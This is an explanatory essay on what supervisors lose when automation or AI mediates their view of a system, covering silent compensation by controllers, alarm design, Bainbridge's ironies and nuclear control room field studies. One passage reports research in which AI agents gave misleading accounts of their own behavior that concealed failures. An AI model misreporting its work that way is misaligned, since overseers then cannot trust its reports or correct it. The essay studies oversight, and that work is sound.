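# Informal cues in human oversight: what supervisors lose when AI controls a system, and whether ecological interface design can restore it

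## What supervisors perceive, and what comes between them and the system

People who supervise machines get some of their information from instruments an engineer chose, such as gauges, alarms and screens. The rest comes from things nobody meant as information, such as the sound of a motor, the heat of a casing or the movement of a control wheel. When a machine takes over moment-to-moment control, the person supervising it usually watches through a screen, and these informal cues may never reach them. People have long asked how much that matters in power plants, cockpits and remotely operated machines, and whether better displays can make up for it. More recently, the same questions have arisen for AI systems that run equipment, or carry out long tasks in software, and then report on what they did.

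### One pump, four places to stand

In a hypothetical example, a worker standing next to a water pump with a worn bearing hears a rough note under the usual hum. The flow and pressure gauges read normal because the pump still moves the right amount of water. The worker is relying on direct perception, which means picking up a system's state with one's own senses, without instruments. The worker can also perceive more by walking round the pump, laying a hand on the casing, or comparing it with the pump next door.

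Even an installed instrument can miss such a fault. *Detection of Pump Degradation* (Greene and Casada, 1995) reviewed how plants find failing pumps for the US nuclear regulator. The testing code of the time required plants to measure overall vibration amplitude, a single number for how hard the machine shakes, but not the vibration spectrum, which breaks the shaking down by frequency. Amplitude monitoring missed the early stages of several pump failures in the US and abroad.

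An overall vibration figure can hide wear. Suppose wear adds a vibration with one tenth the amplitude of the pump's main one, at a different frequency. The overall (root-mean-square) figure is then multiplied by the square root of 1 + 0.01, a rise of about half a percent, which is easy to mistake for noise. In a spectrum, the same wear stands out as a new peak. The ear also separates sounds by pitch, so a listener may notice wear that the overall figure hides. But other machinery may drown out the sound, and hearing that something is wrong does not identify the cause. Greene and Casada report that numerous problems blamed on pumps turned out to be in their motors.

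A supervisor in a control room can't hear or smell the equipment, feel its heat, or walk around it to listen again. They rely on mediated perception, which means learning a system's state through sensors, displays or reports, and it covers only what someone decided to instrument. This is often a good trade, because one operator can follow fifty pumps from a control room and look up last week's trend, which nobody can do by ear. Greene and Casada themselves rate routine spectral analysis above every other way of diagnosing a pump. Still, operators know what they have given up, and some leave the control room to look for themselves.

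Now suppose an automatic controller holds the flow at a target by changing the pump's speed. As the wear spreads and the pump delivers less water per turn, the controller speeds it up. The flow reading stays on target, whereas without the controller it would have fallen and an operator might have asked why. This is silent compensation, in which a controller corrects for a growing fault without any sign that a supervisor notices. The evidence of wear is now in the pump's speed, which helps only if the speed is displayed and someone looks at it.

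In supervisory control, a machine controls a system from moment to moment while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to develop the idea. The diagrams in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) show a computer between the operator and the process. The operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, discovers when it has failed or finished, intervenes, and learns from experience. Sheridan also distinguishes the true state of the process from its measured state. The supervisor sees only the measurements that come back through the computer. A mediating controller is any automatic or AI system that acts on the process and stands between it and the human supervisor. A flow controller is one, but a plain gauge is not, because it does not act on the process. AI agents, meaning software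 that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task in many steps, are also mediating controllers.

Finally, an AI system might run the whole pumping station and write a note at the end of each shift saying that all flow targets were met and no action is needed. Even if the note is true, the supervisor no longer sees the readings or their slow trends, and loses the chance to notice something that nobody thought worth reporting. Engineers used to choose the instruments when they designed the station, and anyone could inspect that choice, but a model selects what to show anew in each report. The note may also be false. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that concealed failures. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational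 Technology* (2025), guidance for industrial plants that the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued with Australian and other allied agencies, lists the risk that the AI's model of the process can drift over time. If the model's criteria for a healthy pump drifted as the pump wore, it would still report the pump as healthy, without concealing anything.

### Tacit signals, and three ways to lose a cue

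The rough note of the bearing is a tacit signal, a cue that people use to judge a system's state although it was not designed as an indicator and is seldom written down. The word "tacit" comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." Polanyi explains this by distinguishing between attending to a thing and relying on it. A doctor who taps a patient's chest attends to the state of the lung while relying on small differences in sound and touch. The doctor may not be able to say what those differences are.

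Polanyi's other well-known example is a blind man's stick. A beginner feels the stick jerk against the palm. With practice, the user stops noticing the jerks and feels the objects at the far end. So a tool between a person and an object need not spoil perception. The stick transmits every contact immediately, and its user can probe wherever they like. A pressure reading gives an operator much less help in judging the condition of a bearing.

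Some tacit signals are not tacit in Polanyi's full sense. Many workers could say "that bearing sounds rough", even though no manual or display specification describes the sound. Polanyi also allowed that people can make some tacit knowledge explicit by attending to the details, as motion studies do for physical skills, though such studies remain incomplete. A designer who asks operators which cues they use and builds a display from their answers will probably leave some out, because the operators cannot list them all.

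When somebody says that a crew "missed" a fault, they may mean any of three things, and the repairs differ.

The first possibility is that nobody measures the cue. If the pump room has no microphone, the sound does not reach a supervisor outside it. The remedy is to add a sensor, and machine sounds can be recorded. For *MIMII Dataset*, Purohit, Tanabe and colleagues (2019) at the manufacturer Hitachi recorded valves, pumps, fans and slide rails in normal and faulty condition, so that others could train software to recognize a failing machine by its sound. The pump faults include leakage, contamination and clogging. *Transformer Based Machine Fault Detection From Audio Input* (2026), which uses the same recordings, notes that only the fans come with a fair number of faulty samples. A microphone gets the sound into the computer, but somebody still has to find out what faults sound like, and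 well-kept plants produce few examples.

A different failure occurs when a system measures a cue but doesn't display it. Vibration monitoring that reports only a single amplitude figure is a nearly pure example. The sensor already picks up a signal that could yield a spectrum, but the summary discards that detail. The remedy is to change what the supervisor is shown, since new hardware on the pump wouldn't help.

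Supervisors can also miss a cue that is displayed. The pump's speed may have been rising slowly on the screen all week, among two hundred other numbers. Adding sensors and numbers makes this problem worse. It calls for a better arrangement of the display, an alarm, or fewer things to watch. Ecological interface design, a method that makes the constraints governing a system directly visible or audible, is mostly aimed at the second and third problems, and it cannot show what no sensor picks up.

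### Bainbridge's ironies

A supervisor with poor information might still cope, given enough skill and time, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes those away too. Her argument starts with the tasks that designers leave to the operator. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, and the operator gets an arbitrary collection of jobs that designers could not think how to automate. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

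Operators usually take over from an automatic system when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than for ordinary running, but manual skill decays without use. A practiced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. One who has only been watching tends to make it swing around the target, and then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over in a hurry acts on what Bainbridge calls "minimum information".

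Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. When a computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more variables, the person cannot check those decisions in real time. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and the computer may have been installed because human judgment was not good enough.

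Bainbridge's short paper presents an argument and reports no experiment of its own. In a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Strauch counted about 1,800 scholarly works citing Bainbridge's paper by late 2016 and judged the problems it raised still unresolved. Those citations show its influence but are not evidence for its argument. Strauch also describes an experiment that does provide evidence, in which Wickens and Kessel found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. The result fits Bainbridge's argument, but on its own it does not show how much of the advantage came from cues felt through the controls and how much from being busy with the task.

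Bainbridge's operator suffers from lost practice, boredom and missing information, and a better display directly addresses only the missing information. An operator with a perfect view of the pump may still have forgotten how to run it. Bainbridge still considered reliable automatic response necessary for failures that unfold within seconds, whatever the investment.

### Oversight bandwidth

"Oversight bandwidth" is used here as a working term for how much a supervisor learns per unit of time about the states that call for intervention, while there is still time to act. It describes what the supervisor stands to lose as a single quantity, though the term has no settled meaning.

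How much a supervisor knows about a system differs from how much data is on the screen, and Sheridan's treatment of knowledge shows why. Suppose a system can be in any of sixteen equally likely states. Someone who learns exactly which one has gained 4 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 16. Someone who narrows it to three candidates, with probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter, still has 1.5 bits of uncertainty and so has gained 2.5. As Sheridan points out, the measure does not account for what the states mean, so four bits about which corridor lamps are lit count the same as four bits about a bearing. It also does not account for truth, so a confident but mistaken shift report can score well. Sheridan therefore adds a separate notion, calibration, for how well expectations match the world.

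Two hundred steady readings, refreshed every second, may contribute almost nothing to oversight bandwidth, while one rough noise contributes a lot. Timing also matters, because a full log read after the pump has seized helps the investigator but comes too late for the operator. No one can measure oversight bandwidth directly, so researchers use stand-ins, such as how many faults people detect and how long they take.

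Recent writing on AI agents uses related terms, mostly to describe the reviewer's workload. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats human attention as the scarce resource and asks which agents deserve scrutiny. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "oversight saturation" for agents that act faster than people can review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that oversight capacity depends on the available evidence as well as on workload. It cites a comparison in which two systems only 0.3 points apart in unaided accuracy needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability target. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much human attention a system will need. But even a supervisor who has all day to watch one pump learns nothing about the bearing if neither its sound nor any trace of that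 sound gets through.

### What current frameworks mean by effective oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, and much of the recent effort to define oversight responds to that law. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, summarizes the legal requirements. Under Articles 14 and 26, oversight takes place while the system is in use, and the overseer must be able to step in, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output. The organization deploying the system must appoint people with the competence, training and authority for the job. The Act specifies little about technical design and leaves it mainly to the developer to work out suitable measures.

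Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which came out of the same seminar. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough. For monitoring to work, the right information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. For intervention to work, a suitable action must exist, and the overseer must be able to act. The monitoring conditions correspond well to the three lost cues. Availability fails when nobody measures or displays a cue, and detection fails when nobody notices it. Interpretation adds a further failure, in which someone notices a cue but misreads it.

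Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They call for adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it and timely intervention. They point out that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Mitchell and colleagues write that a human in the loop is a solution only if that human can "independently see into the loop".

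Independence matters for tacit signals. The worker beside the pump had a source of information that did not pass through the controller, whereas someone must deliberately capture the cues that Gaube and colleagues give as examples, such as confidence estimates, broken rules and unusual patterns in a system's outputs. That is reasonable in a framework for designers, but it means that a cue people use unknowingly could disappear without anyone recording the loss.

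Most of the evidence about such losses comes from conventional automation in power plants, aircraft and remotely operated machines. There is less research on overseeing AI, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes that field as split between controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks and largely conceptual work. Applying the older findings to AI therefore needs justification.

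There is a fair case that the older findings apply to AI. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarize, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg maintained that many of the "new" problems of AI oversight are not new, and human attention has not changed since 1983. Gaube and colleagues agree that the older research addressed similar issues, but they think the scale, complexity and opacity of current AI create new ones, with signals that drift over time or show up only across many cases. The physical setting also matters. A pump run by a learned controller still makes noise, so the older findings should transfer fairly directly. A software agent editing files makes no sound, but it may leave a complete written record of its steps. In that case, the more likely problem is that a cue is not displayed or not noticed, and it is an open question what informal cues the agent's supervisor had to begin with.

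## Theory: why a controller that works well hides the faults it corrects

A worn pump can deliver a steady flow because its controller keeps speeding it up. A few lines of algebra show that any controller that keeps adjusting until the error is gone will hide a fault that develops slowly, and that better control hides it more thoroughly.

### A fault that shows only in the controller's effort

Let y be the output that a supervisor watches, measured as the distance from its target, so that zero means all is well. A disturbance d, such as wear, pushes the output one way, and the controller's action u pushes it back:

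y = u + d

At each step the controller reads y and shifts its action against it by a fraction g of the error:

u(next) = u − g·y

Suppose g is 0.5 and d jumps from 0 to 4 and stays there. The output y jumps to 4, then falls to 2, 1, 0.5 and so on. Each step multiplies y by 1 − g, so it shrinks toward zero for any g between 0 and 2. As y approaches zero, u approaches −d, which here is −4. The fault is still 4, but its size now appears only in u, with the sign reversed.

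Many faults grow over time. To model this, let d start at zero and rise by 0.1 per step, and let u range only from −10 to 10, just as a pump has a top speed.

| Step | Fault d | Controller's action u | Output y | Output without a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5.0 | −4.8 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | −9.8 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.0 | −10.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
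| 150 | 15.0 | −10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The output settles at 0.2, where the correction per step, half of 0.2, equals the fault's growth of 0.1. It stays near 0.2 for about 100 steps, until the controller hits its limit and the output starts climbing by 0.1 per step. A supervisor who watches only y would think the trouble started around step 100. But the fault has been growing from the start, and by then the controller has no capacity left to counter further growth.

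Taking over at that point is hard. If the controller disconnects at step 100 and its action drops to zero, the output immediately jumps from 0.2 to about 10. Woods and Sarter (1998) call this pattern a "bumpy transfer of control" in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a report for NASA on cockpit automation. In their account, the crew learn of the trouble only as the automation nears its limits, and take over late or unprepared. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control.

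The offset of 0.2 is a poor clue to the fault's size because it depends on how fast the fault is growing, not on how large it has become. It is the same at step 20 and at step 100. Raising g to 1 halves it. A supervisor with an exact record of every past output could calculate the controller's action as the controller does, by adding up the outputs and multiplying by g. But nobody does this by eye, and a display that rounds to whole units would show zero for the first hundred steps.

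### Where the information goes

In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, argued that a good regulator blocks information about disturbances from reaching the thing it protects. He imagined choosing between two heated water baths after testing each for a day against similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no clue to the heat or cold it was exposed to. In the same way, someone in a well air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can't tell what the weather is like.

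Ashby also described two ways of blocking it. A tortoise's shell stops blows passively, while a fencer without armor has to watch the opponent closely and parry. The fencer therefore gets information about each attack even though it leaves no wound. Like the fencer, the controller in the equations can cancel d only because something inside it tracks d.

The internal model principle is a related theorem from control theory. As *Regulation without calibration* (2025) summarizes it for linear systems, a controller can regulate an uncertain process exactly only if it contains a model of the external signals it deals with. The stored value u is a very simple model, suited to disturbances that stay constant, so the controller cancels a constant fault completely but lags 0.2 behind a growing one. A suitably tuned controller that also tracked the growth rate would remove this lag, and with it the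 last trace of the fault in the output. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, one can interpret such a model as an estimate that the controller revises as evidence arrives. The controller therefore holds the information that the supervisor is missing.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a continuous-time version of the same equations, with a disturbance that wandered at random and a controller that reacted much faster than the disturbance changed. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlation between the disturbance and the controller's action was −0.999. The correlation between the disturbance and the output was 0.043, which Kennaway treats as indistinguishable from zero. An analyst comparing records of the disturbance and the output would find no sign that one affects the other, although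 the disturbance acts directly on the output. Kennaway contrasts this with a passive system, a ball in a bowl, where a steady push leaves the ball visibly off center.

So far d has been a fault in the equipment. The same equations also cover a worse case, in which d is a sensor error, u is the true output and y is only the reading. The controller drives the reading to zero by pushing the true output off target by the full size of the sensor's error. Someone who looks only at the reading sees perfect control. Here even a display of u may mislead, because the supervisor would naturally assume that the controller is working hard against a real load. To tell a sensor error from a real load, the supervisor needs evidence that does not come from that sensor.

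### What a second, independent cue is worth

Suppose a pump has a fault in 1% of checks. A warning light comes on in 80% of the checks with a fault and 5% of the checks without one. In 10,000 checks, the light will come on in 80 of the 100 with a fault and 495 of the 9,900 without. So when the light is on, the probability of a fault is 80 out of 575, or about 14%.

Now suppose a worker also listens to the pump, and that hearing a rough note is exactly as reliable as the light. Of the 80 faults that set off the light, the worker also hears 64. The worker also mistakenly hears a fault in about 25 of the 495 false alarms. When both cues are present, the probability of a fault is therefore 64 out of about 89, or 72%. The light alone justified only a weak suspicion, but the two cues together are a good reason to stop the pump. Listening is just as useful when the pump sounds normal, because the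 probability of a fault then falls to about 3% even though the light is on.

The calculation assumes that the two cues are independent, meaning that, for a pump in a given condition (faulty or not), an error in one cue makes an error in the other no more likely. A second light wired to the same circuit as the first would leave the probability at 14%. Most real pairs of cues fall between these two cases. If the second cue repeats half of the light's false alarms and nine tenths of its correct warnings, the probability rises only to about 23%.

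Direct perception is valuable to a supervisor partly because its errors tend to have different causes from instrument errors. For example, a drifting flow sensor does not change how a bearing sounds. But the errors are not fully independent. A worker who has already seen the warning light may be more likely to hear something wrong, and a loud pump room makes every pump harder to judge by ear.

If the flow sensor is wrong, the warning light and an AI summary drawn from the same sensors are likely to be wrong together, so the summary is not a second independent cue. A supervisor who treats them as independent will feel 72% sure when the evidence may support little more than 14%. When the controller compensates silently, false reassurance is the more likely mistake, because a normal gauge and a summary reporting normal flow look like two separate signs that all is well. The summary can't add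 evidence that the sensors did not collect, but it can still add to what the light shows. The light reduces the sensor's whole history to on or off, while a model that reads the history may spot a trend.

### What a display can and cannot add

Information theory makes that limit exact. The mutual information between two things is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, illustrates this with a deck of cards. The suit of a randomly drawn card has 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the card is red removes 1 bit, and learning its face value removes none.

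Let X be the state of the pump, Y the sensor readings and Z whatever a computer produces from those readings, whether a graph, an alarm or a written report. The data-processing inequality holds that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I stands for mutual information. The proof is short. Someone who has both the readings and the report knows no more about the pump than someone who has the readings alone, since the report is a function of them. But the information in both together also equals the information in the report plus whatever the readings still add to it. That addition can't be negative, so the report alone can contain at most as much as the readings. If the computer received only the color of a card, no arrangement of the screen will reveal whether it is a heart or a diamond.

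This is why a better display can't make up for a missing microphone. General knowledge can't either. A language model's training data may include a great deal about how bearings fail, which helps in interpreting the readings, but it doesn't include the facts about this particular bearing that the readings leave out.

Displays still matter, because the inequality assumes an observer who can extract everything the data contain, which no supervisor can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that accounts for the observer's limited ability to model and compute. On this measure, computation can create usable information, in violation of the classical inequality. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) combines the two results: transforming data adds no information in the absolute sense, but it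 can expose structure that a limited observer could not otherwise reach.

The output record in the growing-fault example illustrates both. A hundred readings of 0.2 are almost useless to a person glancing at the screen. If the same readings are summed and plotted, they form a line that descends steadily toward the controller's limit. The plot adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it could warn the operator in time to save the plant.

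### Norman's argument: missing feedback

If the evidence of a fault is in the controller's action, a designer can arrange for the supervisor to receive it. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) used this idea in *The "Problem" of Automation* to argue that, in accidents blamed on too much automation, the automation had usually done its job properly but had given the people in charge too little feedback. Norman thought designers omitted feedback because an automatic device can work without keeping anyone informed, so they considered their task complete once the device functioned.

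Norman supports the argument with two thought experiments. In one, a captain hands control to an autopilot, and in the other, to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are automation. In both, something then starts to pull the aircraft to one side, as a failing engine did to a China Airlines 747 in 1985 and a fuel leak did to another airliner. The autopilot compensates, and the crew notice the problem only by chance. The first officer also compensates, but would probably remark, "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more".

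In terms of the equations, the first officer has reported u. The remark is better than a readout of u because the first officer also compares u with what is normal, describes its trend, admits that the cause is unknown, and prompts the captain to look for one.

Norman's cases give mixed support to the thought experiment about what a colleague would probably say. In the fuel-leak incident, a crew member's comment about a puzzling gauge started the search that uncovered the leak. But in a 1979 accident that involved no automation, a commuter aircraft crashed on approach to Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated at the controls. The first officer testified to making all but one of the required calls. The captain did not answer, but this captain rarely answered anyway. Norman also cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an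 approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognize and correct the problem. Norman uses the Cape Cod crash to show that feedback can fail without automation, but it also shows that a human partner may be as silent as an autopilot.

A person can also compensate for a fault without alerting anyone, as a machine does. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) describes an incident in a neonatal ward. A baby's temperature fell at each of four readings, and a trainee nurse turned up the heat in the incubator. An experienced nurse walking past saw that the baby's color was off and its skin mottled, found that a small puncture in its heel was still bleeding, and fetched a doctor at once. The baby was developing sepsis. The trainee had treated each low reading as an error to correct, as a thermostat would,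 without asking why the baby kept needing more heat. The first officer in Norman's example is likewise useful only if he or she finds the extra effort strange.

Norman then concedes that the feedback in the two aircraft cases was "potentially available, but it was not attended to properly", which weakens the phrase "missing feedback". The autopilots turned the same control wheels that pilots use, in plain view of the crew. Norman also took part in an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, where the second officer again missed the position of the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. The participants judged afterwards that the wheel was not a very salient cue.

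A single informal replay proves little, but the concession matters for any theory about lost cues. The wheel physically and continuously showed how much the controller was correcting, which is the kind of cue people fear losing when automation moves behind a screen, and trained crews still overlooked it. Norman's claim survives in a weaker form, that the crews lacked feedback they would notice and understand while busy with something else. Woods and Sarter distinguish data availability, which means that the data exist in some form, from observability, which concerns the work a person must do to get meaning out of them. Their test of a good display is whether it helps people notice more than they were looking for. In the fuel-leak case the data were available, but observability was poor.

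Norman wanted automation to be either simpler or much more intelligent, able to comment on its own work as a colleague would. He thought any competent programmer could write a monitor for a known case, such as growing pressure on the control wheel, but that nobody knew how to handle the next, slightly different anomaly. Language models have changed this because they can comment on situations that no programmer listed in advance. A model's comment still can't contain more information about the system's state than the data the model receives (the data-processing inequality), and someone still has to decide when the model should alert the supervisor and how insistent the alert should be.

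Adding more automatic help can also hide faults. In a seminar talk, Woods (2025) listed findings that automated systems can obscure the misbehavior of other automated systems and, by compensating for it, carry an aircraft into states from which crews find it even harder to recover. In the equations, this means adding a second controller on top of the first, so the supervisor has one more place to look for the fault.

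### Why alarms do not fill the gap

An alarm on the controlled output becomes less useful as an early warning as control improves. If the alarm is set to sound when y reaches 1, it would sound at step 10 without a controller, but with the controller it sounds at step 110, after the controller has run out of range.

An alarm on the controller's action does better. Set at 5, half the available range, it sounds around step 52 and leaves about 50 steps to investigate. But the controller also takes large actions when nothing is wrong. If heavy demand on an ordinary afternoon calls for an action of 6, the alarm will sound then too, and operators will learn to ignore it. Setting the threshold at 9 would avoid these false alarms but cut the warning to about 10 steps. At any threshold, reducing false alarms means later warnings or more missed faults. Woods and Sarter find that simple thresholds tend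 to trigger too early or too late.

A better alarm monitors the controller's effort and the tracking error together. Baldo, Tamssaouet and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Model Drift in Feedback-Controlled Systems via Efficacy and Efficiency Metrics*, simulated a control loop and added a slowly growing drift to its measured output. The tracking error barely changed, while the controller's effort rose clearly. They fitted a line relating error to effort during healthy running, then used standard statistical tests to detect departures from it. With a mild drift, one test raised the alarm about 40 seconds into the run, and with a stronger drift, detection was prompt. This is good evidence that the information in u is usable, and the method needs no extra sensors. But the evidence comes from one simple simulated system, and the researchers have yet to establish how well the healthy baseline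 applies when operating conditions change or someone retunes the controller.

Even good alarms cause problems when there are many of them. If each of 200 alarms sounds falsely once in a hundred hours, the operator gets two false alarms an hour. In a real emergency, many variables cross their limits at once. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, notes in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the incident there.

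Alarms also detect trouble differently from experienced people. In an older model, people tally discrepancies until the total passes a threshold, roughly as an alarm does. Klein and colleagues reviewed a collection of more than 1,000 incident accounts from nurses, firefighters, weather forecasters, naval officers and others, and concluded that the model did not fit. What counted as a discrepancy depended on the person's experience and on how they already understood the situation. The nurse, for example, acted without waiting for another symptom. The accounts are recollections, which the researchers treat as a source of hypotheses and not as a test, but they suggest why a set of separate alarms is a poor substitute for an experienced observer. Each alarm compares one variable with one limit, and an odd color, a slow trend and a small wound that won't stop bleeding may each fall within their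 limits.

A motor makes sound whenever it runs, not only when some threshold is crossed, so a listener knows what normal sounds like. The sound changes gradually, so the listener can notice a drift long before deciding that anything is wrong. An artificial equivalent is not easy to design. Woods and Sarter doubt the value of a tone that plays whenever the autopilot adjusts the aircraft's trim, because it would signal every routine action as well as the extreme ones. They favor feedback that escalates in stages as the automation works harder or approaches its limits.

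Operators still need alarms. Since people can't watch a quiet display for long, Bainbridge held that a rare event which someone must notice quickly needs an alarm, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". She also asked who would notice when the alarm system itself stopped working. An operator who can hear the pump has at least some chance of noticing that failure.

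## Field studies: the cues operators use in power plants and paper mills

In the 1990s, Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns studied how operators monitor a nuclear plant during normal running. They found that operators who doubt a reading sometimes walk out to the equipment to check it. The team observed and interviewed 27 operators at two Canadian plants for more than 200 hours in all, according to *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997). Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, describes one control room as almost entirely analog, with hard-wired gauges and switches, and the other as slightly more computerized.

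### Why operators leave the control room

The team found that the control room's instruments gave operators limited and occasionally wrong information about the state of the plant. Operators sometimes went to look at the components in person, and they valued what they learned there as rich and reliable evidence of the plant's condition. The researchers explained that a machine's sound, heat and look follow from its condition by physical law, with no instrument in between.

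The explanation needs a qualification, because instruments obey physical laws too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Command and Control* describes a reactor incident in which a relief valve stuck open and let water flow into a tank. The inflow raised the tank's pressure from about 20 to more than 260 pounds per square inch, and the pressure pushed down the float in the level gauge. The gauge read −9%, below empty, although the tank had been 52% full before the operators turned on the shutdown cooling system. They took about three hours to realize that the reactor was losing coolant. The float followed physical laws, but less water and more pressure both lower it, and the reading alone can't show which is responsible.

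A sound can be as ambiguous as an instrument reading, but an operator at the equipment can gather more evidence. That seems a better explanation of why operators go in person than any special reliability of the senses. The fieldwork shows that operators trust direct perception more than some of their instruments, but it did not test which is right more often.

The same result points to a limit of simulator experiments. They can show how people use a display, but they will tend to miss the unplanned cues people would pick up from real equipment, because a computer simulation contains only the cues that somebody programmed into it.

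### How operators finish the design

Most monitoring still takes place inside the control room. According to *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (2000), the hard part is picking out and pursuing the relevant findings against a noisy background, rather than spotting a faint abnormality when little else is happening. This finding from the Canadian fieldwork contradicts the common assumption, as Roth puts it, that normal operation is placid and monitoring is therefore a vigilance task, in which a person waits for a rare signal.

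This weakens the part of Bainbridge's argument that rests on vigilance experiments, in which people had little to notice. Operators in these control rooms saw many changes, much of them meaningless. They treated monitoring as problem solving and used what they knew about the plant to decide where to look. For example, an operator who knows that a crew is working on a pump will interpret an alarm from it differently than on another day. Bainbridge's point may hold better for plants that run themselves and show operators fewer changes.

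The operators also altered the control room to suit the work. They suppressed meaningless changes, made important readings stand out, and created information that the designers had not intended. Roth calls this "finishing the design". It also meant the operators could use the panel to keep track of some things they would otherwise have had to remember.

Suppose a tank takes two hours to fill, and its alarm normally sounds only when the tank is close to overflowing. An operator could lower the alarm's threshold to the level they want, turn to other work, and come back when it sounds. The operator would then be using an alarm that the designers meant as a warning as a timer. Or suppose maintenance work keeps setting off a harmless alarm. The operator could silence it for the afternoon to make a new alarm easier to notice.

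Both changes carry a risk. A colleague who has not heard about the lowered threshold may mistake the timer for a real fault, and the silenced alarm will stay silent if a real fault develops. But operators also use these changes to follow the plant's state, which makes them a kind of tacit signal that no designer put there. The team was looking for techniques that no document described, so an engineer who replaces a control room by working from its drawings would miss them.

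*How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) describes a later study at a more modern plant, with more automation and more computer displays. The researchers watched 11 operators for about 88 hours. Even with the computer, the operators still had to finish the design. They used many of the same strategies as those at the older plants, but in most cases carried them out through different behavior.

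Computerizing the control room had changed the operator's job. A hard-wired panel always shows the same gauges in the same places, so operators have to add anything they want for the day's situation. A computer offers far more displays than fit on its screens, so operators have to choose which ones to show. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, which covers the same fieldwork, adds that operators in the newer control room had to know more about the interface, as distinct from the plant.

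The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined that extra work in a separate research project. Its researchers describe a "keyhole effect," in which the computer holds a great deal of information but most of it is off the screen at any moment. An operator may not know that a display exists, may forget to open it, or may decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Operators are most likely to decide this during a major disturbance, when finding the display would interrupt the work of stabilizing the plant. In such cases, the operator misses a cue that the sensor has measured and the computer could show.

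The NRC's researchers found that operators frequently prefer to set up flexible screens once and then treat them as fixed panels, though designers may expect them to rearrange the screens for each new situation. In control rooms that have both screens and old panels, operators in difficulty often turn to the panels. When every gauge has a permanent place, a practiced operator can scan the wall and recognize a pattern with little thought. Screens that change their contents make this harder and make it easier to mistake one display for another.

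The NRC had a team of specialists assess the safety effects of replacing conventional panels in a hypothetical plant with computerized displays, procedures and controls. The team judged the change "likely to be potentially safety significant". This is structured expert opinion, and the researchers say it does not mean that such changes are unsafe. They recommend more screens, displays arranged around the operator's tasks, and limits on flexibility. They also cite evidence that, with experience, operators can come to like a crowded display and work well with it.

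### Seeing colleagues at work

A wall of panels also lets a supervisor see where each person is working. In a typical US control room, two reactor operators carry out procedures under a senior operator. Savchenko, Medema and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comparison of Mutual Awareness in Analog vs. Digital Control Rooms* that each panel belongs to a particular part of the plant, such as the reactor or the steam generators. Just seeing someone at the steam generator panel therefore gives the senior operator an idea of which procedure is under way and whether it is the right one. The switches provide further cues because they click and visibly change position.

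In a digital control room, operators typically sit at separate workstations and can monitor and control any part of the plant from any seat, so someone adjusting a valve looks much the same as someone reading a trend. Crew members have to tell each other what they used to be able to see, which takes time and depends on somebody thinking to speak.

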